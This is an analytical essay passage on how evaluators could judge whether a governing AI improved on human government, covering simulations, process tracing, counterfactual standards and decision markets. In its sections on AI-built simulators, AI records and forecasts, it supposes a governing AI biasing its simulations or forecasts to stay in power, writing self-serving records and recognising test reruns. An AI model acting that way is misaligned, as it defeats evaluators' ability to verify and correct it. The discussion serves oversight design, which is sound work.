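Estimating what human governments would have done requires a model of people, usually an agent-based model. The modeller creates a population of simulated people, companies or governments and gives each one rules for responding to its situation. For example, a company might hire when orders rise, and a voter might turn against a government when prices rise. The computer applies the rules step by step, and the interactions produce the behaviour of the whole population. An evaluator could run the same simulation with and without the AI, as climate scientists run climate models with and without emissions.

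Some of these models have passed demanding tests. *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (Poledna, Miess and colleagues, 2023) describes a detailed model of the Austrian economy whose forecasts could compete with those of standard economic models. But these forecasts were for an economy whose institutions stayed the same, so the Lucas critique still applies.

A simulation's rules are its weak point, because different sets of rules can reproduce the same history but predict different results under a new policy. Language models can let researchers avoid writing the rules by hand. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered survey questions as each person. The model matched participants' answers 85 per cent as well as participants matched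 their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later. When the model received only basic demographic facts, the figure was 71 per cent.

A larger test was less encouraging. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues used extensive data about real Americans to build a simulated version of each person, then compared the real and simulated people on 164 outcomes in 19 studies. The average correlation between a person's answers and those of their simulated version was only about 0.2, and the simulated people differed from one another less than real people do.

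These results are compatible, because a simulation can match many answers without capturing how individuals differ. If 90 per cent of people agree with a statement, a model that always predicts agreement is right 90 per cent of the time but can't identify any of the dissenters. Newer language models may well do better on both tests. But even a perfect simulation of survey answers would not be enough to predict what people's institutions do.

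Sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that two almost identical crowds can behave very differently. In his example, 100 people are in a square, each willing to riot once a certain number of others have started. One person needs nobody else, the next needs one other, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and soon all 100 are rioting. But if the person who needed one other needs two instead, the first person riots alone. A simulation that got 99 of the 100 people exactly right could therefore still predict a riot where there was none.

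Revolutions, bank runs and the collapse of alliances may depend on small differences. A government can also change the rules people live under, for instance by postponing an election or dissolving a court. Evaluators would therefore need to test whether a simulated society predicts institutional change, and there are few suitable cases. Language models have usually been trained on accounts of how past crises ended, so a correct "prediction" of one may be only recall. A fairer test would use reforms that happen after the simulator's training and record its predictions of their effects beforehand. Even good results would show only that the simulator can predict the effects of ordinary-sized reforms under human government.

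Current practice falls well short of such tests. In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), Larooij and Törnberg reviewed simulations whose agents were language models. They found that many researchers judged their simulations by whether the behaviour looked believable. But a simulated parliament can give believable reasons for the wrong decision. Larooij and Törnberg also argue that language models may make validation harder, because nobody can inspect the rules the agents follow.

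### When simulators agree

Using many simulators does not make up for weak validation if they all share the same error. Suppose ten simulators estimate how many preventable deaths would occur in year five without the governing AI, and their estimates average 18 million, with a standard deviation of 1 million. If their errors were independent, the average would be accurate to within about 0.6 million at 95 per cent confidence. But if all ten were built from the same historical record, they might all leave out medical advances that weaker AI would have brought. If those advances would have lowered the toll to 16 million, the average is 2 million too high. Using a thousand simulators with the same omission would narrow the calculated margin of error but would not correct the overestimate.

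Running a simulator repeatedly shows how much luck matters within that model. It doesn't replicate the handover, because every run contains the model's mistakes. Testing the model on new data may not reveal them. Lloyd and Shepherd point out that if the new data contain the same hidden influence as the original data, the test repeats the error.

They give an example from research on storm tracks, the paths that storms usually follow, in the Southern Hemisphere. In 2010, two researchers claimed that the size of a simulated future shift in these tracks was related to how slowly the tracks naturally vary. Six years later, other researchers showed that this relation was an artefact of ignoring the seasons, and proposed a different one that held in winter. In 2023, a third group found that the winter relation came from combining the Pacific with the rest of the hemisphere, where storms behave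 differently. Physical theory had made both relations plausible, but each disappeared when someone checked for the right hidden influence.

Agreement between methods is more informative when the methods are likely to fail for different reasons. This is why the National Academies call for more studies that apply several methods to the same weather event. For the AI, combining a simulation, a forecast from before the handover and the experience of exempted regions would be better than using three simulations. The three methods could still share an error, such as all omitting a new technology that human governments would have had.

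### If the governing AI builds the simulator

A society governed by an AI might also ask it to simulate the world without its rule, since nothing else may be able to model billions of people. Suppose its simulation of the governed world exactly reproduces the real toll of 15 million deaths in a year, while its simulation without the AI gives 22 million. The AI would then appear to have prevented 7 million deaths that year. The match with the real toll gives some reason to trust the parts that both simulations share, such as how diseases spread, but it doesn't test the model of human governments, which is used only for the world that nobody can observe. If the AI wanted to stay in power, it could make the simulated governments slightly more quarrelsome or slower to adopt new medicines, and no later observation would contradict it.

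An honest AI could make the same error. Most of its evidence about people might come from the years of its own rule, when they had grown used to leaving decisions to it. A simulation based on that evidence would probably underestimate how well people could govern themselves if they had never stopped.

Evaluators could depend less on the AI by building their own simulation of the world without it and comparing that with the real world. But any error in the simulation would look like an effect of the AI. If the simulator overstated deaths by a million in every world it simulated, the AI would appear to have prevented a million more deaths than it had. Climate scientists reduce this problem by comparing two simulated worlds, so that errors common to both cancel. Evaluators who did the same would have to simulate the AI's own decisions, and the only system able to do that might be the AI or a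 copy of it.

A sensible precaution is for several independent teams to build simulators before the handover and store them outside the AI's control. Each team would state in advance how the simulated human governments respond to wars, shortages and new technology, and would publish results for a range of assumptions rather than a single figure like the 3 per cent growth in CFCs. The simulators would slowly go out of date. After ten years they would lack unforeseen diseases and inventions, and evaluators would have to decide which of these would also have appeared without the AI. If they asked the AI to update the simulators, the evaluation would again depend on the AI's own judgement of what would have happened without its rule.

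## Tracing causes within a single history

Historians mostly study events that happened only once, yet they can still argue for what caused them. They use evidence from the event itself, such as letters, minutes, dates, and who knew what at the time. Political scientists call this approach process tracing. Fairfield and Charman describe it in *Formal Bayesian process tracing* as drawing causal conclusions within a single case by weighing alternative explanations against the evidence. Because all the evidence comes from what happened, an evaluator in a world governed by an AI could use process tracing without an exempted region or a simulator.

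### Listing the steps and the rivals

Suppose drought ruins the harvest in one province, the AI orders grain from abroad, and no famine follows. To find out whether the shipment prevented a famine, an analyst first lists the steps by which it would have done so:

1. The AI learns of the drought and orders the grain.
2. Ports release the grain and trucks carry it inland.
3. The grain reaches the villages before their own stores run out.
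4. Families who would otherwise have starved live on it until the next harvest.

The analyst then states the most serious rival explanation, which here is that the villages had enough grain in store, and looks for evidence that is likely under one explanation and unlikely under the other. Photographs of families eating the imported grain are of little use, because people with full granaries would also eat free food.

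Bennett (2014), in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research*, distinguishes several tests by what passing them proves. A hypothesis must pass a hoop test to survive, but passing doesn't confirm it. Suppose the hypothesis is that a grain shipment prevented a famine. If the trucks arrived after the next harvest, the hypothesis is false. If they arrived in time, it survives, but the existing stores might have lasted without the shipment. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports a hypothesis, but failing it does little damage. A report from an inspector who arrived unannounced the week before the trucks and found the granaries empty would show that the stores had run out. The lack of such a report would do little to weaken the hypothesis, because there may have been no inspection.

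Analysts should write down what each explanation predicts before they examine the archive, or they may decide afterwards that their favoured explanation predicted whatever they found. Varnum, Hutcherson and colleagues observe in *Predicting The Past* (2026) that few historians have considered making and testing explicit predictions.

### How far a clue should move a belief

Bayes' rule turns these tests into arithmetic:

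odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true / probability of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose the analyst starts with a probability of 0.5 that the shipment prevented a famine, which is odds of 1 to 1. The analyst then finds a letter from a village official saying that the last grain is gone. Officials sometimes claim this falsely to get aid, so the analyst puts the probability of finding such a letter at 0.3 if the shipment prevented a famine and 0.1 if it didn't. The letter is three times as likely in the first case, so the odds become 3 to 1 and the probability rises to 0.75.

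A sceptic who started at 0.1 would move only to 0.25 after reading the same letter. A second letter of equal weight, from an official who knew nothing of the first letter, would raise the analyst's probability from 0.75 to 0.9. If the second official had copied the first letter, the probability would stay at 0.75.

The two tests differ in how much the analyst learns from passing and from failing. With a starting probability of 0.5 and invented figures:

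| Evidence | Probability if the shipment prevented a famine | Probability if it did not | Belief if the evidence turns up | Belief if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks arrived in time (hoop) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| Inspector found empty granaries (smoking gun) | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.42 |

These figures depend on which rival explanations the analyst has considered. If a charity was already feeding the villages, the AI's shipment could have been unnecessary even if the granaries were empty. Once the analyst takes that possibility seriously, empty granaries become much more likely under "it did not", and the smoking gun becomes much weaker evidence.

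Humphreys and Jacobs (2015), in *Mixing Methods*, built a Bayesian framework that combines this kind of evidence with comparisons across many cases. The analyst starts with beliefs about the policy's effects, how likely each case was to receive the policy, and how informative each type of clue is, then uses the data to update all three. With records of two hundred famines, for instance, an analyst could learn how often officials' letters are accurate, which could help in judging a single grain shipment. But there is only one handover, so the analyst has to supply its probabilities from judgement.

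Even a perfect chain of evidence can leave the AI's effect unknown. Suppose every step checks out and the grain fed people who had nothing else. Without the AI, a human relief agency might have sent the same grain ten days later, still in time. In that case, the shipment fed the province, but the AI's rule saved nobody there. Historians have to settle by argument whether the famine would have happened without the AI, whereas climate researchers can use frequencies from a model to estimate the equivalent quantity, called the probability of necessity.

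### Which what-ifs deserve belief

Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, holds that researchers who can't run experiments have only two ways to check a causal claim. They can find other real cases without the cause, or they can imagine the same case without it. One case with one suspected cause leaves −1 degrees of freedom (cases minus causes minus one), so the data alone can't support any conclusion. Researchers who imagine the case without the cause have to support their account with facts about the period and with general principles they didn't invent for the occasion.

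Fearon's main example is the "cult of the offensive", the belief among European leaders before 1914 that striking first brought enormous advantages. Stephen Van Evera argued that it was a major cause of the First World War. He asked what rational leaders would have done if they had understood how strong defenders were, and concluded that they would have mobilised more slowly and that the quarrel between Austria and Serbia would probably have stayed minor. Scott Sagan replied that states had adopted offensive plans partly to protect their allies. With purely defensive plans, Germany might have been unable to help Austria against Russia, and other wars would have become more likely.

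Sagan's objection concerns what the philosopher Nelson Goodman called cotenability. A hypothetical change is cotenable with the facts used to reason about it if they could still have held after it. Van Evera removed the cult and kept the rest of 1914 as it was, but without the cult the rest might have been different too. Fearon expects small causes, such as a single policy decision, to meet this condition more easily than large ones, such as nationalism.

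In *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, first published in 1996, Tetlock and Belkin (2020) proposed a fuller set of standards. A good what-if states exactly what changes and what would follow, and it alters as little of real history as possible. It spells out the principles that connect the change to the result, which must be consistent with each other and with well-established facts and theories. It should also have implications that are testable against real evidence.

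A single decision by a governing AI can meet these standards. If its records show that it nearly sent the grain by sea instead of by rail, an analyst can imagine changing only the route. But a small change may have small consequences. Fearon makes this criticism of Alfred Stepan, who blames the 1964 coup in Brazil on President Goulart's move to the left and his lenient treatment of naval mutineers. Stepan doesn't say what would have happened if Goulart had kept his divided coalition. If no civilian could have governed for long, Goulart's choices mattered less than the conditions he faced.

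The handover is a very large change and, as the earlier comparison worlds showed, removing it leaves many other factors that affect the death toll unspecified. Whether the handover was inevitable doesn't matter here. Jon Elster argued that we can't legitimately ask what nineteenth-century America would have been like without railways if our theory of technology implies that somebody had to invent them. Fearon answers that an inevitable event can still be a cause. The analyst must work out whether removing it would require other changes that also affect the outcome.

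Causes are also harder to trace over long periods because, several decades into the AI's rule, almost any event will depend on something the AI once did. An evaluator can't credit or blame the AI for everything that would not have happened without it. Pascal remarked that if Cleopatra's nose had been shorter, Antony might not have fallen for her and history would have gone differently. The First World War might then never have happened, but nobody blames the war on her nose. Fearon suggests that a cause must make the outcome more likely than it would have been in the many other histories that could have followed.

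### What experts do with what-ifs

Experts often judge counterfactual arguments by whether they fit what they already believe. Tetlock and Lebow (2017), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, asked professional observers of world politics about close calls, moments when a small change could supposedly have made history turn out very differently. Those strongly committed to a general theory were more likely to reject close calls that threatened the theory's explanations of the past. They rarely denied that the small change could have happened, and more often argued that it would have made no difference in the long run.

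That could be reasonable, since someone with good grounds for a theory should doubt stories that contradict it. But experts who disliked open questions also rejected close calls more often, and that dislike is not evidence about history.

Encouraging experts to imagine alternatives can produce the opposite error. In an experiment on the Cuban missile crisis, Tetlock and Lebow had experts break the violent endings into specific scenarios. The experts then rated violence as more likely than before, and their probabilities for peaceful and violent endings added up to more than one. Each route to war looks possible when described in detail, so it is easy to give every route too much weight.

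Hindsight also distorts memory. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock asked experts to recall forecasts they had made years earlier, and they tended to remember giving what happened a higher probability than they had. People who have lived under an AI for thirty years would probably think its successes or failures had been more predictable than they seemed at the handover.

### Why has nobody used nuclear weapons since 1945?

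No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, which is a narrower puzzle than the long peace discussed earlier. The usual explanation is deterrence, meaning leaders feared nuclear retaliation. Tannenwald (1999) argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* that this can't be the whole explanation and that a growing moral prohibition also held leaders back.

Deterrence fails a hoop test as an explanation for several cases in which nuclear weapons were not used. The United States had a nuclear monopoly and then an overwhelming advantage for about ten years, and it later fought North Vietnam and Iraq, neither of which could retaliate in kind. Britain did not use nuclear weapons against Argentina, nor did the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. Non-use in these cases needs another explanation, although deterrence could still explain non-use between the superpowers from the late 1950s on, an account Tannenwald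 finds compelling.

A broader rival explanation relies on other material factors, such as too few bombs, a lack of suitable targets or fear of a wider war. Tannenwald sets out what each account predicts about private discussions among American leaders. If only material factors mattered, leaders would weigh military usefulness, cost and the risk of escalation. If a taboo mattered, some would also mention the taboo as an obstacle or reject nuclear weapons as simply wrong.

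In 1945 there was no taboo against using atomic weapons, and the few officials with doubts had to justify them. By the start of the Korean War five years later, the discussions had changed. Truman's Joint Chiefs of Staff gave material reasons against using the bomb, including a small stockpile and few good targets. But a State Department official warned in November 1950 that world opinion would react far more strongly to an atomic attack than to a conventional one with the same military results.

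The most telling evidence comes from 1953, when Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wanted the freedom to use atomic weapons in Korea. The American stockpile had grown from 250 bombs in 1949 to 1,187, so scarcity no longer explained restraint. At a National Security Council meeting in March, Eisenhower agreed with Dulles that "the tabu which surrounds the use of atomic weapons" would have to be destroyed. Dulles admitted they could not use the bomb given the state of world opinion.

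Eisenhower had a reputation for talking tough to frighten opponents, but here he was speaking in secret to his own advisers. Neither man had a reason to invent an obstacle he resented. The remarks would be very surprising if no such constraint existed, so they are close to a smoking gun.

They are weaker evidence that the constraint decided the outcome. In May 1953 the council approved a plan to attack China with atomic weapons if the peace talks broke down. A few weeks later China accepted terms, and the war ended without the plan being carried out. Tannenwald accepts that non-use was partly luck and claims only that the taboo prevented casual use of the bomb, which gave time for other things to happen.

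A defender of the material account could also reply that Dulles was merely weighing an ordinary disadvantage, the loss of allies. Tannenwald answers that this disadvantage existed only because other people thought the weapon was wrong. The two kinds of factor are also hard to separate in the military arguments. Officers who favoured atomic weapons tended to see good targets in Korea, while opponents tended to see none. Truman's reluctance may also have slowed preparations to use the bomb on the battlefield, and the lack of preparation then looked like a practical obstacle.

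Process tracing can therefore show that a taboo very likely existed and influenced decisions, but it can't establish how many nuclear attacks there would have been without one. Tannenwald says there "might have been more" use, which is about as strong a claim as the evidence supports.

### The records of a governing AI

A sovereign AI could leave a much better archive than any human government. It might include every report the AI received, every option it considered, the reasons it wrote down and the orders it sent. With a saved copy of the system, evaluators could also repeat a decision with one thing changed, which no historian can do with Eisenhower. Suppose they run the copy a hundred times with the drought report and a hundred times without it. If it orders the grain every time with the report and only five times without it, they can be confident that the report led to the order, assuming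 the copy doesn't recognise the test and behave differently.

The written reasons are useful only if they describe what really determined the decision. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 found that language models' written reasoning can reveal a good deal about their decisions but often omits influences shown to have changed those decisions. The 1953 minutes are persuasive because the speakers expected them to stay secret. An AI that knows evaluators will read its records is more like a politician at a press conference. Levy, in *Counterfactuals and Causal Inference*, gives the example of Hillary Clinton, who voted to authorise force in Iraq and said four years later that she would not have done so if she had known what she had since learned. Nobody can check such a claim against events, and an AI could make equally convenient claims about the governments it replaced.

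Even completely faithful records would show only that the AI caused a measure, not the measure's net effect on the world. A grain shipment, for example, may have raised prices in a distant country and caused hunger that nobody connected with the shipment. The records also wouldn't show what human governments would have done instead.

Evaluators also cannot work out the effect of the AI's rule by adding up the effects of its decisions. Suppose a city's water is safe only if a new pipeline and a new filter plant both work, and safe water saves 10,000 lives a year. Removing either one would cause 10,000 deaths a year, so each appears to save 10,000 lives, but together they save only 10,000. If instead two new hospitals could each treat all the same patients, removing one would cause no deaths, so each would appear useless. A government makes millions of decisions that interact in these ways.

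### Forecasts registered before each decision

Evaluators could reduce hindsight bias by requiring forecasts before each decision. The AI or a group of outside experts would predict the outcome of each option and deposit the forecasts with a body that the AI doesn't control. For the drought, they might predict 2,000 deaths with the shipment and 40,000 without it. The claimed effect, 38,000 lives saved, would then be on record before anyone knew the outcome.

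If the AI sends the grain and 2,100 people die, its forecast for that choice was good. Its forecast for not sending the grain is never scored, because nobody sees what happens without the shipment. A forecaster who exaggerated the death toll of every rejected option tenfold would have the same record of accuracy as an honest one. A long run of good forecasts for the policies the AI chose is therefore weak evidence that its forecasts for the rejected policies are good, and the claimed effect of a policy depends on both forecasts.

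This also gives forecasters a reason to lie if their forecasts influence the choice. Economist Robin Hanson calls markets that guide decisions this way "decision markets", according to *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011). Traders bet on the result of each option, and bets on options not chosen are cancelled. The simplest rule is always to pick the option with the best forecast, but *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) warns that this may reward misleading forecasts.

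In an invented case, a city must choose between two plans for stopping an epidemic. A prediction market gives plan A an 80 per cent chance of success, which is correct, and plan B a 40 per cent chance. One expert knows that B's real chance is 70 per cent. Once the city has tried a plan, the market pays each forecaster 100 dollars times the amount by which they reduced the squared error of that plan's forecast.

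If the expert is honest, the forecast for B rises to 70 per cent, the city still chooses A, and the expert earns nothing. If the expert also claims that A has only a 60 per cent chance, the city chooses B, the worse plan. The expert then expects to earn 100 × (0.7 − 0.4)² = 9 dollars for improving the forecast for B, and loses no money for lying about A because the city never tries A.

Yiling Chen and co-authors proposed a remedy that *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) sets out formally. The decision-maker draws the option by lottery, and every option has some chance of being drawn, though the best forecasts can get most of it. The payment is divided by the probability of the option drawn, the same weighting that corrected the yearly lottery between human and AI rule. The expected payment then no longer depends on which option is likely to win:

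| Rule for choosing the plan | Expected payment for honesty | Expected payment for lying about plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Always the best forecast | 0 dollars | 9 dollars |
| Lottery with weighted payments | 9 dollars | 5 dollars |

Under the lottery, the expected loss from lying is 100 × (0.8 − 0.6)² = 4 dollars, because the city might still try plan A.

The drawback is that the city sometimes has to use a plan it expects to be worse. If plan B has a 5 per cent chance of being drawn, the overall chance of success falls only from 80 to 79.5 per cent. But if the forecasts say an option would kill a billion people, giving it one chance in a thousand means a million expected deaths. A government that faced a thousand such decisions a year would have a 63 per cent chance each year of drawing at least one disastrous option. Cutting the chance to one in a million reduces the expected deaths per decision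 to a thousand, but the payment would be multiplied by a million whenever the option was drawn, and forecasters who had been wrong would owe more than they could pay.

If people removed dangerous options from the list first, nobody could score the forecasts that led to their removal, and an AI that wanted to avoid a policy would only have to persuade people that the policy was dangerous. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests asking instead for forecasts of a proxy, and using those forecasts to pick an option without a lottery. For two vaccines, the proxy might be a laboratory result that will become known for both, whichever one the government buys. This can work for vaccines, but no laboratory result indicates how a change in the world's government would turn out.

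*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* also considers forecasters who care which option wins, so that payment for accuracy has to outweigh what they gain by influencing the choice. A governing AI might care a lot about some decisions and very little about money. It would also carry out the policies whose results it had forecast, so it could make a prediction come true by working harder on the options it had recommended.

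These problems are worst for the option of ending the AI's rule. The AI might forecast that 22 million people a year would die of preventable causes if it handed power back to human governments, compared with 15 million under its own rule. Scoring that forecast would require a random draw with a real chance of selecting human government, and the AI would have to step down if that option were drawn.
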